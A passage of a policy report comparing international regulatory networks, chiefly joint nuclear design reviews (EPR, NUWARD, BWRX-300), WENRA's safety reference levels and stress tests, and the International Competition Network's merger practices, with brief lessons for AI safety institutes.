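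An expert committee that advises France's nuclear safety authority (ASN) met in June 2009. ASN's *Avis relatif à l’examen de l’architecture générale du contrôle-commande* (2009) records that the committee accepted Teleperm XS for the most important safety functions but found that EDF had not yet shown that SPPA-T2000 met the requirements for the functions assigned to it. In October, ASN told EDF this and asked it to study a different design.

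The three regulators had noticed related weaknesses through different approaches. The British put much more weight on probabilities, while the French wanted proof, component by component, that the industrial platform met the standards. They also disagreed about whether the two platforms were different enough from each other. The French committee thought they were, despite some shared industrial history, while the British reviewers wanted more evidence.

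### The joint statement and what followed

On 2 November 2009 the regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*. They wrote that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence because of "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between control and safety systems. EDF, the other prospective operators and Areva had already agreed to change the design. The regulators expected similar but not necessarily identical solutions in the three countries, and specifically allowed for different kinds of backup.

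Areva replied that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR, as World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reported.

| Country | Main changes or additions | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A backup without computers; one-way data links from the protection system; better displays and manual controls; lower reliability claims | Closed the formal issue in November 2010, with details still to settle |
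| France | Some protection functions of SPPA-T2000 duplicated on Teleperm XS | Lifted its reservations in April 2012 |
| Finland | A separate analogue backup | Approved the overall architecture in April 2014, but asked for more analysis of possible failures |

ONR, the successor to HSE's nuclear directorate, reported the revised British figures in its *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011). The reliability claimed for SPPA-T2000 fell from one failure in 10,000 to one in 100, and the claim for the new backup was one in 1,000. If Teleperm XS does no better than the usual limit of one in 10,000, the three systems together still reach one in a billion (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³). Each claim is now easier to believe, but the total still depends on the systems failing independently, and the British regulator asked for more proof that they do.

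France chose a computer-based backup. ASN (2012) explains that the duplicated functions protect the reactor if SPPA-T2000 fails during certain accidents. When the French regulator presented this conclusion to MDEP in January 2012, its American, British and Finnish counterparts said they would continue their own analysis. So even the regulators that had signed the joint statement did not adopt the French conclusion as their own.

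According to MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), the regulators began with the impression that the EPR was a standard design, then discovered that the control systems for Finland, France, the United Kingdom and China all differed. Some differences came from national rules, and others from what the customer wanted or the designer preferred. The regulators warned that an extra backup doesn't always make a plant safer, because staff have to maintain and calibrate it, and mistakes in that work cause many of the faults that disable several systems at once.

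Each regulator raised the problem in its own national assessment, and the Finnish and British objections came months before the statement. Cooperation seems to have helped more in getting the design changed than in identifying the problem. In its April letter, HSE, the British regulator, pointed out that Olkiluoto 3 had a hardware backup, which suggested that one was "reasonably practicable" in Britain too. Because Areva was supplying the Finnish backup, it and EDF could hardly argue that one was impossible. HSE sent a copy of the letter to France and planned to send it to its MDEP partners.

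The French regulator also publicly criticised a reactor on which two large French companies depended. The bank regulators in the leaked Basel votes, by contrast, tended to oppose rules that their national champions disliked. A nuclear accident would harm France first, so the French regulator had a strong reason of its own to be strict.

The EPR group's work also contributed to more general guidance. The group asked MDEP's digital systems group to look at complexity, which few existing standards addressed directly, and the digital systems group published a common position on simple design in 2013. It later published common positions on small embedded digital devices and on systems that start up when they shouldn't.

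### Inspecting component makers and protecting secrets

Manufacturers of reactor parts also have customers in several countries, so MDEP's members arranged two kinds of shared inspection. In a witnessed inspection, foreign regulators watch another regulator's inspection. In a multinational inspection, one regulator leads under its own rules and others take an active part, then use whatever findings apply under their own regulations. A multinational inspection saves the other regulators a separate visit only where the requirements overlap, so the members also compared their quality assurance requirements and later shared the results of their national inspections.

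Reviewing a design together requires regulators to share more sensitive documents than inspecting a factory does. A vendor may worry that a dozen regulators will have access to details its competitors would like to see. MDEP kept its papers in a password-protected library. According to NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report* (2026), every member could open the general area, but only the regulators in a particular working group could open that group's restricted area. Members could use the information only for their own regulatory work and had to protect anything its owner considered confidential. If a regulator from outside the programme asked for proprietary material, the secretariat had to get permission from the country that supplied it or forward the request to that country.

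Some obstacles remained despite these rules. Countries had different terms for sharing information, and some exchanges raised questions about export licences. The members also found it difficult to decide when to include companies in meetings. They needed the designers to answer technical questions, but the NEA reports that having industry present could stifle discussion between regulators.

### What became of the programme

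In 2015 MDEP's leaders decided to concentrate on particular designs and move the general subjects elsewhere. The groups on the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 closed in 2021, and some of the remaining EPR work went to the NEA's permanent committee of regulators. In 2022 a smaller programme with a new board took over the work on the VVER and the HPR1000.

The programme now has six members: Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The United Kingdom left the HPR1000 group in late 2022. Alexey Ferapontov, deputy chairman of the Russian regulator according to Rostechnadzor (2025), became chair of the board that year and served for more than three years, even though the NEA, which runs the secretariat, had suspended Russia's membership. The programme has started groups on small light-water reactors and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. None of the three regulators that signed the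 EPR statement is still a member, so Western regulators now cooperate mostly elsewhere.

### Small reactors and earlier reviews

Small reactors give regulators a new reason to work together. Their makers hope to save money by manufacturing many identical units, which is hard if each country's regulator asks for changes. In June 2022 the French, Finnish and Czech regulators began a joint early review of NUWARD, EDF's design for a plant with two 170-megawatt reactors. None of the regulators had received a licence application, and EDF could still change the design fairly cheaply.

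The regulators chose five subjects, including passive cooling (which works without pumps) and the risks of putting two reactors in one building. They added a sixth, the use of probabilities in safety analysis, after it came up in a meeting. For each subject, EDF sent documents at least a month before a technical meeting, and the regulators sent questions at least a week before it. About a month after the meeting, the regulators met without EDF to compare conclusions. They then wrote a joint summary of where they agreed and disagreed, and why.

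The three regulators finished their joint review of EDF's NUWARD design in a year. SÚJB's *NUWARD SMR Joint Early Review Pilot Phase Closure Report* (2023), signed by the heads of all three, calls the exercise highly beneficial but says that the French side needed more staff than a national review would have taken, and that the Czech side, which involved ten experts, had more work than it expected. Agreeing on the summaries and answering EDF's questions about them took the most time.

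If a regulator normally needs ten months of expert time to review a subject, and a joint early review takes three, the joint review saves time only if the later national review takes less than seven. The saving also depends on the design staying much the same. Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuward SMR clears second review phase* reports that in July 2024 EDF said it would rework NUWARD around proven technology. Some of the first year's detailed conclusions may therefore no longer be much use.

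The regulators evidently thought the method was worth keeping. Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined for a second phase, and ASNR's *Small modular reactors* (2025) announced that phase's results in December 2025. A third phase has since begun. Finland's regulator has led a similar review of the LDR-50, a small Finnish heating reactor, with regulators from the Czech Republic, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine.

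The United States and Canada have gone further and cooperated on licensing. Their regulators signed a memorandum on small and advanced reactors in 2019, and in September 2022 agreed to work together on the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor from GE Hitachi. The choice was practical because utilities in Ontario and Tennessee were planning to build the reactor and were also working together.

In 2023 the two regulators jointly reviewed GE Hitachi's plans for a containment building made of steel plates and concrete. They then jointly reviewed a formal report that GE Hitachi submitted to both. The American regulator, the NRC, says each agency used the results in its own regulatory process. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Canadian regulator found GE Hitachi's proposed safety strategy generally consistent with its rules, but that some parts needed more work.

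The British regulator joined the memorandum in March 2024 and has been carrying out its own assessment of the BWRX-300. All three regulators keep their independent authority.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried to spread such methods through its Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, which began in 2022. One of its first working groups set out to design a voluntary joint pre-licensing review for a larger number of countries. Another developed a six-step process for using assessments that other regulators have already made. In August 2026, according to ONR (2026), the IAEA published a toolkit of templates and questionnaires that regulators had developed together for applying that process. The toolkit should help a regulator that has never reviewed a small reactor, but it is too new to show results.

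### Did joint review save time, and why is there no joint licence?

Participants generally think joint review is worthwhile. NEA reports that common positions avoided some assessment work and that discussions helped regulators discover safety issues. Rumina Velshi, then head of the Canadian regulator, called the joint evaluations with the Americans "a game changer" in a 2023 speech quoted by Power Magazine. But these are participants' own judgements, and nobody can observe how long separate reviews would have taken.

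There is better evidence that joint review improves the questions regulators ask than that it saves time. The British regulator, for instance, said it had benefited from the experience of countries that were further ahead with the EPR. But the joint review of NUWARD took extra effort at first, and Olkiluoto 3 had long delays despite cooperation between regulators. Dalton (2014) reported in *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System* that the plant was about seven years late by April 2014, partly because of the work of verifying its control system documents.

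These reviews have not led to a joint licence, even though the regulators have much less reason to undercut one another than bank supervisors do. The reasons are partly legal. A requirement may be a binding decree in the Czech Republic but only guidance in Finland and France, and a regulator can't always change its country's rules by itself. In the NUWARD review, the regulators used the common reference levels of European nuclear regulators, but concluded that international standards generally support only approval in principle. They also warned that making one design meet every national practice might be impossible, or might even make the reactor less safe overall.

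The regulator that licenses a plant is responsible for defending that decision at home and supervising the plant for decades. It can use a foreign analysis, but it must understand the design well enough to act if something goes wrong. The American, British and Chinese regulators exchanged information about the AP1000 for years, but each made its own finding that the design met its national regulations.

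Countries also build at different times. The EPR was already under construction in Finland and France while the British regulators were still reviewing the design, and the American and Canadian regulators left the control systems group when their own EPR reviews stopped. According to NEA, the biggest obstacle to taking part in MDEP was "other regulatory work of higher priority".

AI institutes could review a frontier model in much the same way, by agreeing on a few subjects, questioning the company together and recording where their conclusions differ, without having to reach a joint verdict. They would need rules for confidential material and enough time before the model's release for the company to change it. The EPR case also suggests that an institute could gain leverage by learning which safeguards a company has already accepted in another country.

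## How European nuclear regulators measured themselves against common levels

Regulators who review a reactor design together still have different rules for the other plants in their countries. In Europe, the heads of the nuclear safety authorities founded the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) in 1999. Through it, they have compared their national rules, and the plants that operate under them, with a common list of requirements.

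### Judging the candidates, then themselves

The EU was preparing to admit countries in central and eastern Europe. According to the German Environment Ministry's *WENRA*, seven of the candidates had nuclear power: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Nuclear safety was one of the conditions for joining, but the EU had no detailed safety law to test the candidates against. It adopted its first general directive on nuclear safety only in 2009.

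According to WENRA, governments were asking their regulators how safe the nuclear plants in EU candidate countries were, so the regulators of nine EU countries and Switzerland answered together. Nuclear Engineering International's *WENRA reports on EU candidates* says the group met the candidates' regulators and plant operators. The western regulators' second report found that regulation was in line with western European practice in three of the seven candidate countries, but not in Bulgaria, Lithuania, Romania or Slovenia. EU governments drew on the reports in the entry negotiations, in which Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to close eight Soviet-designed reactors.

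Western European countries had each developed their own nuclear safety rules from the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so practice varied. In November 1999 the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) set up a working group to find the differences that mattered for safety. Nine countries tested a method on a few subjects. In 2003 the regulators of the EU candidate countries joined WENRA, and all 17 countries then took part in the main study.

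### How the regulators wrote the levels

A *reference level* is a single requirement for operating plants. The first reads, "A written safety policy shall be issued by the licensee." Others cover matters such as staff training, ageing equipment, fires and accident analysis.

For each of 18 subjects, one country's regulator wrote a first draft of the common levels (WENRA, 2006). The draft combined the most important IAEA requirements with key recommendations from the IAEA's safety guides. The working group turned all of them into "shall" statements, so members had to test themselves against the IAEA's recommendations as strictly as against its requirements.

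Any country could also propose one of its own rules. The rule had to apply to existing reactors and be stricter than the IAEA standards, and the group had to accept it by consensus or majority vote. The group added very few rules this way, partly because many members had helped write the IAEA standards. So the levels were mostly a selection from existing international standards, which probably made them easier to agree on.

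The first set had about 290 levels. Members revised it in 2007 in response to comments, with most of the technical comments coming from plant operators. They revised it again in 2008, mainly because the IAEA had published new requirements for management systems. The 2014 version had 342 levels, and the current one has 362. The levels concentrate on subjects where members expected to differ, so meeting all of them doesn't guarantee that a country's plants are safe in every respect.

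### Two letters for every level

Each country answered two questions about each level, giving a letter for each answer. The first was whether a national requirement matched the level, and the second was whether all the country's operating plants met it.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Yes |
| B | No, but the difference is justified from a safety point of view |
| C | No, and the country should close the gap |

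A country would get a C for its rules and an A for its plants if its plants already met a level that its rules didn't require. WENRA counted only published, formally issued requirements that applied to all operators. It did not accept voluntary agreements with the industry, because operators might abandon them when their finances or management changed. A country could claim a B if, for example, the plant concerned was about to close.

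The countries then split into two groups and questioned one another's evidence. If a group found a justification too weak, the country had to provide more evidence or change its code, and it got a C in the meantime. The reviewers became stricter over 18 months. At first they accepted rules that were broadly similar to a level, but later they looked for each of its key words. All the countries revised their earlier answers.

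| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| Plants | 88% | 6% | 6% |

Plants matched the common levels much better than national rules did, partly because operators often did what their regulator wanted without a formal requirement. But the figures for plants are less reliable, because reviewers could read the regulations themselves but mostly had to rely on the regulator's account of what was happening at a plant.

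The rules were weakest on safety policy and on procedures for emergencies and severe accidents. No country required plant staff to practise switching from emergency procedures to severe accident guidelines, although plants in nine countries did so. The Fukushima accident five years later showed how much such preparation could matter.

The newer members did not always do worse. Bulgaria, one of the four countries that had fallen short in 2000, had already put about 240 of the levels into its rules while rewriting its nuclear law. Among the older members, Germany had 90 gaps, and Belgium's rules covered only a minority of the subjects.

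The Basel Committee gives a country an overall grade, but WENRA warned against using its codes to compare countries. A C could mean that an entire level was missing or that just one key word was. This made the results less useful to the public, but also gave regulators less reason to hide a gap.

### Closing the gaps by 2010

In December 2005 the heads of the regulatory authorities committed to bringing their rules up to the common levels by 2010. Each country published an action plan for the levels on which it had been rated C, and WENRA checked progress every year.

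WENRA (2011) reports considerable progress, but several countries were late. Belgium's rules had dealt mainly with radiation protection, so its regulator started a high-priority project in 2007 to write a new safety regulation, which the king signed in November 2011. Switzerland's rules covered about 80% of the common levels by the deadline. Sweden said it would miss the deadline, mostly because of a merger of two authorities and changes in the law.

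As with the Basel standards, the officials who made the promise could not always keep it alone, because in some countries the government or parliament had to approve the new rules. But a list of gaps that foreign colleagues had checked probably helped regulators that wanted a new law, much as IOSCO's screening gave securities regulators a list to show their legislators.

### The stress tests after Fukushima

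On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later, the EU's heads of government asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) drafted a specification for the review in April. In May the European Commission agreed on the final version with the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), an advisory group founded in 2007 following a Commission decision, according to the Union of International Associations' *European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG)*.

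In the stress tests, operators had to assume that a plant's defences failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and work out what would happen. In an ordinary safety analysis, the operator instead shows that the plant can survive the accidents it was designed for. The tests covered extreme natural events, the loss of power and cooling, and the management of severe accidents. One aim was to find "cliff edges", where a slightly worse event has much worse consequences.

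Suppose a plant is designed for a flood of 5 metres, and its emergency generators stand at 5.5 metres. The plant has a margin of half a metre, but a flood of 5.6 metres would disable all the generators. The operator has to assume that they have failed. If the batteries last eight hours and the fuel begins to overheat dangerously three hours later, staff have 11 hours to restore power. A mobile generator that takes 14 hours to arrive would be too late, so the plant needs one on higher ground nearby.

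The tests had three stages.

| Stage | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | End of October 2011 | Analysed their own plants and proposed improvements |
| National regulators | End of 2011 | Checked the operators' work and wrote a national report |
| Peer review | April 2012 | Experts from other countries examined the national reports and visited each country |

The tests covered about 145 reactors in 15 EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine. The review teams came from these countries' regulators, other EU states and the Commission, with observers from the IAEA, Croatia, Japan and the United States. In March 2012 they visited one plant in each country. These sites had 43 reactors, about 30% of those in operation.

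In October 2012 the Commission reported that no plant had to close for safety reasons, but nearly all needed improvements. Operators had not used current standards to calculate the earthquake risk for 54 reactors and the flood risk for 62. At 81 reactors, emergency equipment was not stored where it would survive widespread devastation. Thirty-two reactors lacked filtered vents, which release pressure from the building around the reactor while holding back most of the radioactive material. The Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion.

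Each country then wrote a national action plan, and the regulators reviewed one another's plans in 2013 and 2015. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of the NAcP* (2013) argued that Spain's plan ignored some weaknesses of the Almaraz plant.

Many improvements took a long time. WENRA (2023) compared plants with ten common levels for severe accidents, most of them about equipment that the stress tests had also examined. All participating countries met five of the levels, and one or two countries met each of the other five only partly. Twelve years after Fukushima, for example, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic were still building systems to cool molten fuel.

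Some of the safety equipment predates the tests, so they can't take credit for all of it.

### Emergency power in Hungary

ENSREG also asked WENRA to write new levels on some subjects. WENRA changed or added 101 levels, including a new set on natural hazards, and published the revised list in September 2014. Its 17 members agreed to put the new levels into their rules, with a target date of 2017. Their countries had 136 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*.

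One of these levels, F4.17, deals with what went wrong at Fukushima. It begins "Adequate power supplies during DEC shall be ensured". DEC stands for "design extension conditions", which are accidents worse than those the plant was originally designed to withstand. The rest of the sentence requires operators to take into account what staff need to do in such an accident, how long they have to do it, and external hazards such as earthquakes.

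WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) describes how members checked one another's rules as they stood in October 2015. Hungary's regulator sent in a self-assessment, answered 85 written questions or comments on all the levels, and met five other regulators in its group. Its code for level F4.17 was C because its rules didn't yet include that level. Only a third of the countries met it. Hungary planned to add this and its other missing levels to a new safety code by the end of 2017.

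In 2023, after the rule had changed, Hungary's plants still met F4.17 only "partially". Extra diesel generators for extreme natural events were not finished, and the site could not yet manage for 72 hours without outside help.

The progress of all the members looks like this:

| Date | Levels examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 101 new or revised | Between 13% and 87% of countries met each level |
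| January 2018 | All 342 | 3 of 17 countries reported no gaps in their rules |
| January 2026 | All 362 in the 2020 version | Most countries reported fewer than 10 gaps |

The later figures come from two WENRA reports, *Status of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) and *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026). The figures are self-reported, and members have not finished checking those from 2026. The counting rule is strict, though, because a draft waiting for parliament counts as a gap.

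In the peer review, countries often lost a few of the As and Bs they had given themselves. Some regulators did much more of the reviewing than others. Germany reviewed almost every country, including those outside its own group, while a few regulators are not listed as reviewing any. Austria also reviewed many countries, although it has no operating nuclear power plants and was only an observer. It has long objected to its neighbours' reactors, which gave it a good reason to review them carefully.

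The hardest dispute concerned the United Kingdom. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and leaves most details open. In one guide, the British regulator told its inspectors to treat all the levels as "relevant good practice", rather than transposing each one. Several members questioned this, especially since some of the regulator's other guides still cited old versions of the levels. WENRA eventually accepted the method but left the United Kingdom out of the percentages, because it could not review British implementation level by level. The method may well work, but it makes the United Kingdom difficult to compare with countries that rewrite their regulations.

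### From voluntary levels to an EU directive

According to EU Monitor, the EU amended its nuclear safety directive in July 2014, taking account of the stress tests and WENRA's safety requirements. Member states had until August 2017 to write the changes into national law. The amended directive set a new objective of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding large or early releases of radioactive material. WENRA had already written a similar objective for new reactors. For older plants, the directive's objective helps identify which improvements are reasonably practicable.

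The directive gave governments a legal deadline for a closely related task, though it did not make the reference levels binding. Spain and the Netherlands planned to put some of their missing levels into law along with the directive.

Both the directive and the levels call for "timely" improvements, but several countries told WENRA that the word was hard to use in a regulation. WENRA set up a group to write guidance on it.

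The directive also made regular peer reviews compulsory. At least every six years, countries choose one safety topic, assess their own plants and have other countries examine the results (EU Monitor). The first review, in 2017 and 2018, dealt with ageing. It found no major deficiencies in how countries managed ageing at power plants, but the work at research reactors was less systematic. WENRA then revised its levels on ageing (WENRA, 2021). The second review, on fire protection, began in 2023.

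In a reversal of the usual order, a network without a treaty developed the method before the EU made a version of it a legal duty. By then, regulators had shown that they could review one another without giving up their authority, which must have made the duty easier for governments to accept.

### Sabotage, aircraft and the operators' own analysis

Environmental groups and Günther Oettinger, the EU's energy commissioner, wanted the stress tests to cover terrorist attacks and deliberate aircraft crashes. The regulators refused to include sabotage. They argued that the stress tests were meant to be public, while details of a plant's weak points must stay secret, and that in some countries other authorities were responsible for security. Governments set up a separate group of security experts, which exchanged good practices but did not inspect plants. The reference levels also leave out security.

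The regulators also pointed out that operators had to assume a loss of power and cooling whatever the cause, so the tests covered some effects of an aircraft crash. This is a fair answer for those effects, but a large aircraft could also break open a building or start a fuel fire, which an analysis of lost power would not cover. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the results of such a test, but it doesn't explain why security-cleared experts from other countries couldn't review them in private.

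Critics also objected that the operators had tested themselves. The regulators replied that the operator is legally responsible for safety and knows the plant best, and that both the national regulator and foreign experts checked the work. However, the foreign experts had only a few days in each country and could not redo the calculations. WENRA's 2023 comparison of plants relied on information from the participating countries, and the report acknowledges that nobody verified conditions at the plants. Greenpeace (2021) pointed out that the 2014 levels had not been fully adopted, which WENRA's own figures confirm.

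AI institutes could check their own work as WENRA did, by asking whether their written procedures match an agreed practice and whether their staff follow those procedures when they run an evaluation. Each shortfall (a C in WENRA's grading) would go into an action plan rather than a ranking, which might make institutes more willing to admit weaknesses. But WENRA could take most of its common levels from existing IAEA standards, while the institutes would probably have to write many of theirs from scratch.

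## How much organisation a network needs: the International Competition Network

The International Competition Network (ICN) has never had a permanent secretariat. IOSCO and the Basel Committee each have one, which supports the work when a securities regulator applies to sign IOSCO's memorandum or bank supervisors assess another country's rules for the Basel Committee. The ICN's members are competition agencies, which prosecute cartels, stop dominant companies from abusing their power and decide whether companies may merge. By 2022 it had 141 member agencies from 129 jurisdictions, according to ICN (2022), but no building, no employees and very little money.

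### Founded while trade negotiators were stuck

In the 1990s the European Union wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to agree on common competition rules. The WTO set up a working group in 1996, but the United States was sceptical of binding rules and many developing countries didn't want to negotiate on competition at all. WTO members dropped the subject from their trade talks in 2004.

In 1997 the US Justice Department set up an advisory committee on international competition policy. According to ICN's account of its origins, the committee's final report of February 2000 proposed a "Global Competition Initiative" where officials, companies and non-governmental organisations could consult one another. A year later, more than 40 senior officials and practitioners discussed the idea at Ditchley Park in England. Agencies from 14 jurisdictions launched the ICN in New York on 25 October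 2001, 20 months after the report.

The founders could move this fast because they asked little of governments. The ICN needed no public funding or ratification, and it would "advise and try to persuade, but not direct nor demand", according to a column in Competition Policy International (2021). They based its constitution, the four-page *Memorandum on the Establishment and Operation of the International Competition Network*, on that of a network of consumer protection agencies. The memorandum rules out a permanent secretariat "for the time being" and leaves the secretarial work to the chair. The host pays for each conference, and everyone else covers their own costs.

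### How the members run it

A steering group of about 21 agencies chooses the projects, admits members and picks event hosts. It decides by consensus, which the ICN's *Operational Framework* (2025) defines as almost all members supporting a decision or abstaining. Unlike in the Basel Committee, a single agency therefore can't block a decision.

The network does most of its work through five working groups, which deal with cartels, mergers, abuse of dominance, how to run an agency, and how to argue within government for competition. Up to four agencies co-chair each group for three-year terms, and members mostly confer by email and video call. Heads of agencies meet once a year, most recently in Manila in May 2026.

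Lawyers, economists, academics and representatives of businesses and consumers take part as "non-governmental advisors". They can comment on drafts, contribute to projects and speak at conferences, all by invitation and at their own expense. They have no say in the network's internal decisions.

The ICN has gradually acquired a little more structure. One agency on the steering group now oversees a secretariat and shares the work with several others, for two-year terms that the steering group can renew. These agencies keep the records, run the website and ask members for contributions once a year. The Italian authority took over the lead role shortly before the 2025 conference, according to ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2024/2025* (2025). The ICN therefore has a secretariat of sorts, staffed by employees of national agencies.

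### One merger, many filings

The ICN's best-known work deals with the problem of notifying many countries of the same merger. During the merger boom of the late 1990s, more and more countries began to require notification, and each wrote its own rules. A company buying a foreign competitor might have to file in a dozen countries and wait for most of them before completing the deal.

Suppose a company that sells in four countries buys one that sells in only two of them. Under rule A, the companies must file wherever their combined local sales exceed €100 million. Under rule B, they file only where each has local sales of at least €20 million.

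| Country | Buyer's sales | Target's sales | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €500m | €80m | File | File |
| 2 | €300m | €40m | File | File |
| 3 | €200m | None | File | No filing |
| 4 | €150m | None | File | No filing |

Rule A produces two extra filings in countries where the target sells nothing. The merger is unlikely to change much for customers there, but the agencies still have to spend time on it.

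Different timetables cause further delay. Suppose the companies agree in principle on 1 January and sign a contract on 1 March, and every review takes three months. A country that accepts early filings can finish by 1 April. A country that requires a signed contract can't finish before 1 June, and the deal has to wait for it. The two agencies would also find it harder to compare their findings.

The merger group surveyed members and advisers about their practices, then wrote down the ones on which it found agreement. The first *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures* date from September 2002, and the ICN had adopted eleven by April 2005. Each consists of short statements followed by comments.

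The practices recommend something like rule B. Under the text that ICN amended in 2017, a country should claim jurisdiction only over mergers with a "material nexus" to it, which means that at least two of the parties, or the target alone, must do significant business there. Thresholds should use figures such as sales or assets rather than market share, because companies can argue for months about what the market is. Companies should be able to file once they intend in good faith to go ahead. If they can't complete the deal without approval, the country shouldn't set a filing deadline, because they already have good reason to file quickly.

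ICN's *Implementation Handbook* (2006) then collected laws and rules from countries that already followed some of the practices, so an agency that wanted reform could show its legislators text in use elsewhere.

### Did national laws converge?

By April 2005, 46% of the member jurisdictions with merger laws had made or proposed changes that brought them closer to the practices, according to ICN (2005). Nearly two thirds of those that had made changes and gave interviews said the practices had played a role. Russia's agency, for example, used them to persuade legislators.

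Other countries followed different models. Latvia followed EU law without consulting the practices, and New Zealand wanted to match Australia. Norway copied the EU's rules, assuming they already conformed to the practices. The ICN's light structure worked partly because the OECD, which has a large permanent staff, was promoting similar reforms. The OECD adopted a recommendation that closely follows the practices, and several agencies said that its peer reviews had helped them reform.

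Two surveys allow a rough comparison over time. Anderson and Culliford (2021), in *Surveying the Surveys*, give these figures:

| Share of respondents whose rules… | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| require a substantial local link | 69% | 91% |
| count the target's business but not the rest of the seller's | 41% | 71% |
| use objectively measurable thresholds | 66% | 70% |
| let companies file before signing a contract | 57% | 81% |
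| set no filing deadline if the deal must wait for approval | 59% | 81% |
| allow discussions before filing | 70% | 86% |

The first survey covered 57 members and the second covered 80 jurisdictions, so some of the improvement may come from who replied. But even if all 57 replied again and all 23 newcomers already accepted early filings, about nine of the original 57 would have had to change their rules for the share to reach 81%.

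A bigger weakness is that members graded themselves in 2016. 91% said they required a substantial local link, but 38% said the buyer's local business alone could trigger a filing, as under rule A. If every member answered both questions, at least 29% contradicted themselves. In WENRA's reviews, regulators from other countries would have challenged those answers.

Respondents followed between 34% and 95% of the practices in the survey. Members most often blamed the gaps on the cost and difficulty of changing legislation and of winning support for reform outside their agencies.

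Some countries have also moved away from the practices. Germany and Austria added thresholds based on the price of a deal, which can catch a large company buying a start-up with many users but few sales. Anderson and Culliford, who helped draft revisions to the practices as outside advisers, regard this as a step backwards and aren't sure there was a problem to fix. The German and Austrian agencies needed more than 30 pages of guidance to explain the new thresholds.

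The advisers have a point about the burden. But because their clients want fewer filings, they may also be slow to see a gap in the rules, much like the drug companies that helped to write the ICH's guidelines on cancer tests. The conflict of interest is milder here because agencies also save work when they stop requiring pointless filings. About 78% of the mergers notified to the European Commission in 2019 went through its simplified procedure.

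### Signing up to fair procedures

An agency can join the ICN without promising to follow any of its recommendations. In 2019 the network tried something slightly firmer, the Framework on Competition Agency Procedures, which sets out how agencies should treat the companies they investigate. The subject needed attention because, in the 2016 survey, 26% of respondents said they wouldn't explain their concerns to the merging companies before an in-depth review, and 39% said companies couldn't withhold confidential communications with their lawyers.

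The framework grew out of a proposal that Makan Delrahim, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, presented in June 2018. The ICN adopted its version on 3 April 2019 and opened it to all competition agencies, including non-members, on 1 May, according to FTC (2019).

An agency joins by registering. Under the text ICN adopted, a registered agency intends "in good faith" to follow the principles as far as its own law allows. The principles include telling companies what they are accused of, letting them respond to the evidence, giving written reasons and allowing an appeal to an independent court or tribunal. Within six months, the agency must fill in a public form describing its procedures. If its law prevents it from applying a principle, it can declare and explain that limitation on the form.

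Suppose a Korean company complains that a foreign agency won't show it the evidence. If that agency and Korea's have both joined, Korea's can ask for a confidential dialogue, though the company can't insist on one. The foreign agency must give the complaint "full and sympathetic consideration", but decides for itself whether to change anything.

O'Brien (2019), in *ICN's Framework for Competition Agency Procedures, Part 1*, argues that registering for the framework makes an agency more accountable than belonging to the ICN alone. O'Brien was a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission and co-chaired the ICN group that promotes the network's recommendations. The argument seems right, but registering adds only a little accountability. Nobody checks an applicant's powers as IOSCO does, and there is no penalty for breaking the principles. Participants review the framework at least every four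 years, but their reports can't name an agency without its consent. An agency that already treats companies fairly can join with almost no effort, so a long list of participants wouldn't prove that the framework had changed much.

It also needs upkeep. In 2025 and 2026 the German, Polish and American agencies that lead the framework had to ask participants to update their contact details and forms, according to ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026).

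### What other networks pay for

Four of the older networks have a permanent office. All four offices are small, with at most a few dozen people.

| Network | Location | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Basel | Mostly officials on loan from members | BIS |
| FSB | BIS, Basel | Permanent staff and officials on loan | BIS |
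| IOSCO | Madrid | Its own employees and officials on loan | Members' fees |
| ICH | Geneva | Its own employees | Members' fees |
| ICN | Whichever agencies take a turn | Officials of those agencies | Members' budgets; voluntary contributions |

The source of the money matters as well as the amount. The BIS spares the Basel Committee from collecting fees, but central banks own the BIS and already have a lot of influence over banking regulation. The ICH's early dependence on drug companies' money became an embarrassment, and it had to reform its funding.

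The ICN's costs are harder to see because they are spread across national budgets. Its five working groups have up to 20 co-chairs between them. If each position takes a quarter of one official's time, together they amount to up to five full-time jobs, not counting the work of hosting conferences. Agencies with staff to spare can take on this work more easily, and therefore have more influence over what the network produces. Marvan (2025) acknowledges in *Chair Andrea Marvan's Vision for the ICN* that most members lack the resources to participate fully. The ICN has limited funds to pay for some of them to travel to its events.

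### What a secretariat adds, and what the ICN gains without one

A permanent staff keeps track of what the network has done. The ICN built an online tool that let agencies compare their merger rules with the practices, and based its 2016 survey on it. Anderson and Culliford reported in 2021 that the tool was out of date and no longer worked on the website. They said this would be easy to fix, which suggests that it stayed broken because nobody had the job of fixing it.

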